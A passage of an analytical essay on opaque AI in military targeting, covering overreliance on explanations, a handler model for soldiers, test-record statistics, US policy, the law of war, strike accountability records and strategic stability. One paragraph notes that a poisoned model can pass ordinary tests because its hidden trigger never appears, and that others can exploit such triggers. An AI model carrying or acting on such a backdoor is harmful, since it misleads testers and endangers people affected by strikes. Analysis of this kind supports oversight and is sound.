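This evidence of overreliance is compatible with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. A heat map can expose a mistake if it highlights a road, because anyone can see that a road is not a launcher, but one that highlights a blurred vehicle gives an operator nothing to check and may simply be reassuring. The finding that more detail made Israeli personnel as willing to act on software as on human intelligence does not show that they approved the right strikes.

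### Wood's case for handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in a 2024 article that militaries do not need to see inside a system to use it responsibly. Wood observes that a soldier can use a rule-based weapon properly by knowing when it works and when it fails. Knowing why may help the soldier learn this faster, but does not require an engineer's understanding. Even real opacity may matter little where mistakes about targets are unlikely, which Wood thinks is true of dogfights between jets.

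Wood thinks explanations of truly opaque systems help designers and troubleshooters far more than users. If a weapon runs without supervision, nobody is there to read them. An explanation prepared beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter a target. If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the detail that matters, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. Wood also worries that explanations could become a "check box" that lets commanders give a system to people who barely know it.

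Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people act as "handlers" of opaque systems, as soldiers do with combat dogs. A handler can't read a dog's mind but learns, by training with it, when it is likely to misbehave. Wood claims to recognize six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, including one that means the dog knows there is food nearby and wants to reach it first. He doubts that a stranger could tell them apart, even with a written description.

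A handler would start working with the system during its training, learn what data went into it, watch its mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide whether using it was lawful and safe, and answer for the result. Afterward, the handler would help engineers find out what had gone wrong and have a say in retraining.

Wood does not want this familiarity to become blind trust. He follows the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who separate trust in a system's ability and reliability from trust in its ethics and sincerity. A system may find enemy vehicles reliably but take no account of nearby civilians. A handler could trust it to find the vehicles but not to decide whether to strike them.

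The proposal would give users much more experience than a general course on AI would. It would also make a named person responsible for saying no. But it depends on how well a handler's experience in training carries over to war.

### Where a handler's experience runs out

A handler learns how a system behaves in the conditions where they have worked together. Wood accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI and expects a good handler to know this. But the handler still has to notice when an environment is new in a way that affects the model. Shaya's networks lost much of their accuracy when the radar viewed vehicles from a different angle, a change that an operator might think unimportant. The handler may also get no warning of the kind a frightened dog usually gives, because a recognizer may score an unfamiliar image higher than a familiar one.

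Wood lists other differences between dogs and software. A fault in a networked system can spread to many weapons at once, while a dog's mistake is more likely to stay local. Software can fail because of poisoned data or electronic warfare. An update can also replace the model overnight, when the handler's intuition is still based on the old one.

The 2024 article also assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems to avoid wrong targets, even if that means missing some real ones. Lavender's users described the opposite. A handler who sensed something was wrong would have had to refuse targets that superiors were demanding.

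The Minab strike supports Wood in one respect, because staff who knew Maven well might have realized that it did not check for outdated intelligence. But familiarity with the software would not have revealed that the building had become a school.

Wood concedes that explanations might either help a handler who already knows a system or create a false sense of security and dull the handler's instincts. Wood calls for experiments with real teams. One useful test would compare experienced handlers with newcomers, first on familiar terrain and then on terrain that neither they nor the model had seen.

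### What a clean test record shows

Unlike a handler's feel for a system, a test record gives a number that other people can check. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

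(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3 / n

A system with a higher failure rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Average failures this allows at 1,000 nominations a day |
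|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If a system fails once in 300 trials, testers can claim only that its failure rate is below 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1%, they would need about 470 trials in total with no second failure.

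The bound on the error rate holds only if the trials are independent. Thirty thousand frames from a drone video of ten trucks are closer to ten trials than to 30,000, and ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 26%. The bound also applies to the whole mix of cases in the test, not to each type of case. If 30 of 30,000 test images show ambulances and the system makes no errors, the test supports an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for the mix but only below about 10% for ambulances.

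### Why the result may not hold in war

The calculation assumes that cases in war resemble those in the test. If a fraction q of them come from new conditions, the overall failure rate is:

p_overall = (1 − q) × p_tested + q × p_new

Suppose 5% of wartime images come from conditions that nobody tested, and the system fails on 40% of them. If it fails on only 1 in 10,000 images in tested conditions, its overall failure rate is still about 2%, which is 200 times the tested rate. The 40% is invented, but testers cannot rule it out without trying those conditions.

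Enemies make the problem worse because they look for failures and repeat them. If a recognizer misses one launcher in 10,000 because of an unusual paint pattern, an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint every launcher that way. A poisoned model can pass ordinary tests because the hidden trigger never appears in them. DARPA's researchers found that attackers do not need the exact trigger, and Turek notes that people other than the original attacker could therefore exploit the model.

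A test record applies to one version of a system, so engineers cannot simply carry it over after retraining. Rerunning the old test images takes little effort and may catch new mistakes. But if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same images, those images are no longer an independent test, and the 3/n rule no longer applies.

Explanations can make testing more efficient. If heat maps suggest that a recognizer relies on roads, testers can collect images of launchers in forests instead of more desert images. An engineer has time to check whether the heat map is right, but an operator may not. Guiding tests is probably the best military use of explanations, and it fits both Wood's argument and DARPA's experience with tools for developers.

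### American military testing in 2025 and 2026

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt. It also calls for personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology but, as Wood points out, does not explain how they should get it. Because the directive is about weapons, it does much less to regulate decision-support systems such as Maven.

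In June 2025, Carol Kuntz, a fellow at CSIS, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and War* that the US Department of Defense could not confidently predict how accurate its AI would be in combat and did not appear to be developing the tools to do so. Some programs had excellent measures, but Kuntz saw no sign of department-wide ones that could inform decisions in the field or in a command center. The department's principles call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Kuntz considered them worthy but far from sufficient. Errors can come from the training data, the algorithm or the user's reading of the result, so testing the model alone would miss some of them.

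In the report, Kuntz favors a network that could find hundreds or thousands of targets across a theater of war and assign weapons to them, sometimes autonomously, because this might help stop a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But Kuntz argues that nobody could responsibly authorize such a network without being able to predict its errors. Outsiders may not know of classified work on this problem, but a commander would need the results.

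Kuntz proposes that several combatant commanders and the Pentagon's AI office develop competing tools for a few years. The defense secretary would then choose the best. The commanders would also test new ways of fighting in closely measured war games. CSIS's *Help Wanted* reports a recommendation that targeting and firing algorithms need explicit approval in the rules of engagement. It also argues against using generative AI for final targeting and firing decisions.

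In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of major weapons to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office does not do all military testing, but it gives Congress and the secretary assessments that are independent of the services that want to buy the weapons.

According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the fiscal 2026 defense bill both called for AI governance frameworks and teams from across the department to manage and assess models. They also directed the department to adopt commercial AI. The teams could set common standards, but they would still need testers, realistic data and time.

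Time may be the scarcest resource for testing. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for the ability to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but language models are slow to test when a person has to judge each answer. At an hour per answer, 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts would need 125 days to check 30,000 answers, and by then the department might well have replaced the model.

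## Law, secrecy and accountability after a strike

A commander who uses software that nobody can explain must still obey the law of war. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the United States and Israel accept its core rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. These rules set no maximum error rate and do not explicitly require systems to be explainable, so lawyers disagree about whether a commander may rely on an opaque one.

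### What an attacker has to do

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Under the protocol, if they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A program's overall accuracy does not show whether there is doubt in a particular case. If its nominations are right 90% of the time, that figure is the same for a man whom a drone has filmed carrying rockets and for a man whose phone belonged to a militant last month. An officer needs to know the basis for each nomination to see that the evidence against the second man is weak, because the names and the accuracy figure do not show it.

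Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A network that gives each target a single priority number shows neither the harm nor the advantage, so an officer has to estimate both from other evidence.

Lawyers assess proportionality one attack at a time. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, objects that 1,000 strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. The same is true of any large bombing campaign, but software makes such campaigns easier and may apply the same hidden trade-off to every target. If a model consistently gives too little weight to civilian deaths, each target nomination may look like a close call, and reviewers will see the pattern only if they compare hundreds of them.

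Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military. To decide what still needs checking, they have to know what the software has already checked. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff reportedly mistakenly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

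States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts such reviews as a matter of policy. Reviewers need to know how the weapon will behave where the military intends to use it, but they do not need a reason for every future target. It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review.

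### Whether a commander needs reasons

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, set out the current disagreement as ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). One is whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how the system produced them.

The argument for requiring reasons starts from the fact that people, not machines, owe these duties. To verify a target, someone has to compare it with evidence. A commander who can say only that the system nominated a building has not done this, and has failed in the duty even if the building turns out to be a barracks. Boothby adds that a system may get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in war with disastrous results. A recognizer that finds launchers by looking for desert roads would do this. He also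 points out that people can usually identify and learn from a human mistake, but may not find the cause of an AI system's mistake in time, or at all.

A written reason does not solve the problem if nobody has checked it. Livingstone reports that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A military lawyer could start from such a draft. But a language model can write a fluent case for a target regardless of why it ranked the target highly, so a written justification is poor evidence that anyone weighed it.

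The opposing argument is that the law requires commanders to act reasonably on the information they have. They have long relied on radars they could not build and on informants whose motives they could not fully know. On this view, a tested recognizer is one more source, and relying on it is reasonable if its record is good enough. The Lieber Institute article gives this view some legal support. Boothby writes that the state is responsible for deciding whether a system is acceptable, and that commanders are entitled to assume the systems it issues them are lawful but must stay within any limits set by the weapon review or the instructions for use. He thinks the same probably applies to systems that only advise.

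The comparison with radar and informants is imperfect because a commander can question an informant, or ask an engineer in what weather a radar produces false echoes, but must rely mostly on tests to learn when a trained recognizer fails. Boothby accepts that a weapon review covers only the intended circumstances of use and that the army needs fresh legal advice if these change, but an army may not notice a change that affects the model.

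Boothby says testers must have a complete list of what can make the system perform badly, including bias, hacking and a misread instruction, and test for all of it. They must also find out whether the system will reliably warn its operator when it is not working as designed. No one can write a complete list for a large trained network, and its scores may stay high even when it is failing. If reasonable reliance on a system is an excuse only when the system has passed these tests in full, the excuse would cover few of the systems that armies now use.

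Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a minimum level for each use. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. He also discusses AI systems that pass results to one another, and such levels would be hard to apply to them. If four linked models are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time, so a reviewer who has approved each model separately still has to test them together.

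The case for relying on software is fairly strong for identifying objects, because testers can compare a recognizer's answers with the truth. It is much weaker for judging proportionality, because no test set contains the correct answer to whether four civilian deaths are excessive for a particular target. Testers could at most measure how often the software agrees with the officers whose judgments it learned from.

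Reliance also makes it harder to say who should answer for a mistake. The commander relied on the weapon reviewer, who relied on the testers, who relied on what the developer told them about the training data. The developer may reply that the military supplied bad intelligence. Each may have acted reasonably. The state remains responsible for what its forces do. To convict an individual, however, a prosecutor generally has to prove what that person knew or intended, and honest trust in an approved system is a plausible defense.

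### The American rule and the word "appropriate"

The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and tactics must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapons. Neither phrase requires a person to approve each target or know why the weapon chose it.

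Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, objects that the directive does not explain what "appropriate" means or who decides. There is a case for flexibility, since a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a strike planned over several days. But without a definition, an investigator would find it very hard to show that someone had broken the standard.

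According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, the directive calls for a new review after a substantial change to a model but does not define "substantial" or specify how often to recheck a model that keeps learning. The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which probably leaves out much advisory software.

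The rule may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a hasty revision could weaken testing. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly forces, including attacks that follow a decision-support system's recommendation. He also wrote that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into harming an ally's civilians to get the ally to expel American forces.

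The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is probably still in force.

Congress may write that wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 repeats the phrase about human judgment and calls for designs that keep "ultimate human responsibility" with commanders and operators. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not describe what that judgment would involve, but would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and to share details of its AI safety tests. Those requirements would probably do more for accountability than the phrase, because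 they would give people outside the department something to check.

The Pentagon does not always closely follow its guidelines for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the results, released in October. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a military that stops monitoring a model after deployment may not learn that the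 model's test results no longer apply.

### What the UN talks agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, and activists mainly blamed Russia and the United States. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

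On November 21, the members agreed instead that a group of government experts would spend two years developing an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

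The International Committee of the Red Cross has made the demand that bears most directly on opacity. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Its 2021 position describes unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this standard concerns effects rather than a network's weights, an opaque weapon that behaved consistently in good tests might meet part of it. Explaining those effects seems to require more than a test record, and how much more would depend on what states decide is sufficient. Until states adopt an instrument, the talks add no new duty to understand a weapon. Even a strong treaty might not cover decision-support software, because the talks are about autonomous weapons.

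### Rules based on how systems behave

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, written by researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College, aims to avoid arguments over what counts as autonomous by applying extra oversight to any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, machine learning must contribute, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises. A radar-seeking missile with simple fixed rules would not meet the criteria. The paper lists Maven and Lavender among existing systems that do, although a person approves their targets.

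The paper makes five proposals:

1. Ban AI from making decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy.
2. Develop international standards for testing military AI through a voluntary group of states that would keep revising them.
3. Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
4. Clarify when civilian AI models, data centers and researchers become lawful military targets because armed forces use their work.
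5. Have universities and companies disclose military funding and keep civilian research separate from military work.

The second proposal is the most relevant to opacity. The researchers want standards for how well a system performs, how much its performance drops in new conditions, and how developers record its failures. They put real-world performance ahead of interpretability because there is no good standard for interpreting complex models. This places them closer to the reasonable-reliance side of the dispute over whether commanders need reasons, although they would demand much stronger evidence than armies now publish.

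Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal secrets. This makes agreement more likely, but other states and the public would have to trust the government's account of the results. The British government's 2024 guidance goes further by proposing third-party audits, but it is not binding. Even good tests before deployment would not show an investigator what happened in a particular strike.

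### A black box inside a secret institution

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of opaque AI and government secrecy a "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. Even if the Pentagon published every file about a strike, readers could not tell from a network's weights why it had nominated the target, and the Pentagon could still classify the explanation if researchers learned to explain the network perfectly.

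Government secrecy and the opacity of AI both hinder the people who are supposed to check the government from inside. In her review of the book, Patel explains that government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, why it failed, or whether officials used AI to write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

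Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses and require reports to Congress, similar to those it already receives about covert action. Patel supports more reporting but sees a practical difficulty, because covert operations are separate events, while a system like Maven may run all day and contribute a little to thousands of decisions. Congress would have to specify which decisions it wanted reported, and its staff would need the expertise to understand the reports.

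One workable trigger for reporting would be any strike in which AI helped choose the target and civilians died. To report these strikes, the military would need to know which ones met both conditions.

### Two strikes with an uncertain AI role

On the night of February 2, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few meters away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Also in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the military was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats".

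Two years later, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the mistake. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. In another reply, the spokesperson said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

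Airwars takes this to mean that the military cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on AI. The spokesperson's statement concerns only one strike and one official's remark, and it does not prove that the military keeps no records of AI use. The two replies can both be true if the investigators never looked into the software. Airwars, which has read hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. If nobody was looking for AI, "no indication" of it is weak evidence that it was not used. The replies also do not establish that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death.

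AI's role in one attack in Syria took about seven years to become public. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader, American helicopters attacked a vehicle near the village of Barisha, killing two farm workers and blowing off the right arm of a third, Barakat. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, a detail that emerged only in Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

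Maven may well have detected a vehicle correctly, but the crucial question was who was in it. The ground commander called in the fatal attack, and without the review, outsiders cannot tell whether the commander had other evidence or treated the detection as a sign of an enemy.

### Fewer people to investigate

The Pentagon has also lost people and tools for investigating civilian deaths of any kind. In 2022 it adopted a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had not fully met any of them by September 2025, when the plan was due to end.

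Some of the delay came from slow hiring and weak oversight before 2025. After officials proposed major changes in February 2025, parts of the department stopped paying for a new civilian-harm database that had been due to begin operating that October. They also lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The inspector general warned that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security published the stronger claim that the department is already violating the law. A senior Pentagon official did not accept that the department needed a new plan to ensure compliance.

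The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The database could have helped corroborate them. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection center called the findings a "whitewash" that understated the damage. The review covered civilian harm in general, not AI, but even a detailed record of a model's output is of little use unless someone is assigned to compare it with what happened on the ground.

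### The contractor's limits and the military's

Contractors know things about a model that the military does not, so they might act as a check on its use. Patel doubted this in 2025, because AI companies were pushing hard for national-security agencies to adopt their products. Anthropic later became a partial exception when it refused to remove safeguards that bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. According to Airwars, reports that US forces had used Claude in a January 2026 raid in Venezuela added to the tension between the company and the Pentagon. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", although US forces were reportedly still using Claude in Iran.

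An elected government can reasonably argue that law and public policy should determine how its army fights, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. A supplier can reasonably argue that it knows where its model is unreliable, and that a customer's right to take a risk does not oblige anyone to sell the model. The law is vague on how much human judgment is appropriate, and neither argument settles who should decide in such cases.

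The dispute also shows how opacity can limit what a model's developer and its user know about each other's work. The Pentagon cannot tell from Claude's weights how Anthropic's training affects the model's advice about targets, and Anthropic may see little of what officers do with that advice on classified networks. Suggesting targets for a person to approve does not seem to violate either of the company's limits, but only the military would have records showing whether that person checked the suggestions or approved them in seconds.

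Congress has started to examine these issues through the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which held a House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), on September 16 with one Democratic and one Republican chair. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to ensure control and discussed auditing decisions afterward. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics center. None was a Pentagon official or contractor, so the hearing could not establish what approval involves in practice.

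### What a record would have to contain

An auditor would need the military to save several things at the moment of decision, because it may be impossible to reconstruct them later.

| What to keep | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| The inputs, such as images, intercepts and database entries | Whether the mistake was already in the data |
| The exact version of the model and its settings | Whether it gives the same answer again |
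| The score | How close the object was to being left out |
| The threshold, and who set it | Whether a stricter setting would have prevented the nomination |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the screen showed any evidence against the target |
| The time taken and the files opened | Whether the reviewer had a chance to find that evidence |

The two-weight recognizer mistook the truck on the desert road for a launcher. Suppose the record gives a score of 0.71 and a threshold of 0.6, and shows that an officer approved the target after 40 seconds without opening any other file. Investigators could run the saved model on the saved image to confirm the score. They would see that a threshold of 0.8 would have kept the truck off the list, and could ask whoever chose 0.6 to justify it. They could also cover the road in the image, run the model again and find that the score fell.

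For a language model, the record would also have to include the full prompt, the documents the search software retrieved, and the settings that control randomness. The military would also have to keep old versions of the model, which may be difficult if a contractor runs it on its own computers and replaces it every few months.

The military could store records with still images without serious difficulty. At 100 megabytes per nomination, 1,000 nominations a day would take up 100 gigabytes, so one day's records would fit on an ordinary laptop. Video would need far more space. Commanders may have stronger objections, because the records would be valuable to an enemy who stole them and could expose officers to blame for choices they made under fire. The military could reduce both risks by encrypting the records and limiting who may open them, but the records would be of little use if only the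 unit under investigation could open them.

Parts of such a system already exist. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images for the US government, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. If that notice stayed attached when someone copied the product into a target file, Central Command could much more easily answer a question like the one about al-Rawi. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a September 2026 rule that requires Pentagon software teams to record which models, versions and major datasets they use to write or test code. The rule doesn't cover targeting, but it shows that the Pentagon considers such records practical.

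Even a complete record would leave some questions open. Investigators can rerun a large network on altered images to learn what affects the score, but this doesn't fully explain how the network reached it. A forty-second review may mean that an experienced officer recognized the vehicle at once or that a tired one just pressed a button. To estimate whether the model's nomination swayed the officer, investigators could show other officers the same image without the nomination and count how many choose to attack. The record would also omit candidates the model scored below the threshold, unless the military saved them.

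A complete record can also be false. A full log of the Minab strike might have shown only that the site was listed as military and that an officer approved the strike, with no sign of an error. And if a record showed that an officer approved a strike expecting four civilian deaths, people would still have to judge whether four was too many.

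## Uncertainty between rival militaries

A government might show the record of a mistaken strike to its own investigators, but probably not to a rival. Rivals have to judge a military AI system from outside, often with little information. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) examines what this uncertainty could mean for arms races, deterrence, crises and wartime escalation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) also addresses the subject.

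### How hidden software could destabilize a rivalry

Horowitz's argument starts from the premise that autonomous weapons may act faster than weapons that wait for a person, and that people may have less control over what they do in battle. A rival could plan for both properties if it could measure them, but both depend on software, which is hard to judge from the outside. Two drones from the same factory can look identical even if one recognizes nine launchers in ten and the other recognizes one in ten.

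In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Paul Scharre write that the shift from hardware to software could make it harder for leaders to judge who is stronger, raising the risk of miscalculation. They add that AI that analyzes intelligence could instead make military power easier to judge, which might prevent some conflicts.

A state that cannot tell how good a rival's software is may assume the worst and hurry to match it. The rival may take this as a threat and hurry too. *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* describes a workshop whose participants worried about such an "insecurity spiral". Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

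*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) found that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race, and in an interview published by Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defense budget. Horowitz and Scharre worry more about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side cuts testing because it fears the other will deploy first. Such a race does not require a large budget. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days is consistent with this concern, but does not prove that fear of a rival is the reason.

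Speed could also lead to hasty first moves. Horowitz and colleagues write that if a nuclear-armed state feared a rival could disarm it before it had time to respond, it might automate more of its launch process, put its forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or plan to strike first. The first three are meant to make retaliation more certain, but they leave less time to discover a false alarm. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz has also warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

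War could also escalate by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without knowing it is crossing a rival's red line. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat fires on a foreign coast guard ship. The foreign government has to decide whether someone ordered the attack, the software malfunctioned, or the boat followed its programming in a situation nobody had foreseen. If the boat is out of radio contact, its owner may be unable to call it back even after both sides agree to stop.

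People have caused such problems without software. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Germany and Britain at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz, ending the restraint.

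### When striking first looks safer

An invented case shows how doubt about a rival's software can change a decision. Suppose a state expects to lose 100, on some scale of harm, if its rival disarms it. It expects to lose 10 if it strikes first, and nothing if it waits and the rival does not disarm it. Let d be the chance that the rival disarms it if it waits. The expected loss from waiting is 100 × d, so striking first looks better when:

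100 × d > 10, or d > 10%

The chance of being disarmed depends on two other chances:

d = a × s

Here a is the chance that the rival attacks, and s is the chance that its attack destroys all the state's nuclear weapons. The state puts a at 25%, but s is harder to estimate because it depends on the software the rival uses to track mobile launchers. If that software is poor, s is 10%, and if it is good, s is 90%.

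| Chance the state gives to the software being good | s | d | Lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.5% | Wait |
| 30% | 34% | 8.5% | Wait |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | Strike |
| 100% | 90% | 22.5% | Strike |

Suppose the rival's software is poor, but the state thinks it has an even chance of being good. This uncertainty raises d from 2.5% to 12.5%, and proof that the software was poor would remove the reason to strike. A rival that exaggerates the quality of its software to deter an attack could provoke one instead.

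Uncertainty can also discourage a strike. If the software is good but the state thinks there is only a 30% chance of that, the state waits. Proof that the software is good would raise d to 22.5% and make striking look better than waiting. Openness about military AI therefore reduces the danger only if the facts it reveals are reassuring.

Each side's fear can also increase the other's. The state that waits when d is 8.5% may realize that its rival is just as unsure about the state's own software, and may be tempted to strike first for the same reason. If this realization raises the state's estimate of a from 25% to 35%, d rises to 11.9% and striking looks better than waiting, although neither side's weapons have changed.

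Doubt about one's own software works against striking. The loss of 10 assumes that the first strike succeeds. Suppose it succeeds with chance r, and that otherwise the rival retaliates and the state loses 100:

expected loss from striking = 10 × r + 100 × (1 − r)

If the rival has 20 mobile launchers and the state's software has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is 36% (0.95^20). Even if the state destroys every launcher it finds, its expected loss from striking is about 68, so it should wait unless d is above 68%. Horowitz and colleagues argue, without these numbers, that even a low chance of one weapon surviving could deter an attack, since that weapon could destroy a city.

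This restraint depends on leaders knowing that their software is fallible. If they believed it had a 99.9% chance of finding each launcher, they would put the expected loss from striking at about 12, and would prefer to strike when d was 12.5%. An opaque recognizer with high confidence scores could encourage this mistake.

No real leader has such numbers, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the estimate. Horowitz and colleagues cite an article by political scientist Dan Reiter subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". The numerical example is better for showing which beliefs push leaders toward a first strike than for estimating how likely one is.

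### Why missiles are easier to count than models

A state needs a factory to build a missile and a silo, vehicle or submarine to launch it. Satellites can photograph many of these, and some Cold War treaties relied on each side's own intelligence to detect cheating. A machine-learned model can be copied on a computer, leaving nothing for satellites to photograph. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, and that a state can update software much faster than it can build another missile.

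Arms control works less well when rivals cannot see what each other is doing, because a state has less reason to keep a promise if it cannot tell whether its enemy is keeping one. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states obeyed the laws of war mainly when their enemies did too.

If a state handed over its software, inspectors could read the conditions under which a rule-based weapon fires, but they could not read them from a learned model's weights. Mittelsteadt (2021) writes in *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown's CSET, that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher such software. Interpretability methods can recover some of how it works, but inspectors would not have years to work or the owner's cooperation.

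The inspectors could run the model on their own images instead, but the results would have the same limits as any other test record. They would also need the thresholds and the written software around the model. The owner could change any of these later.
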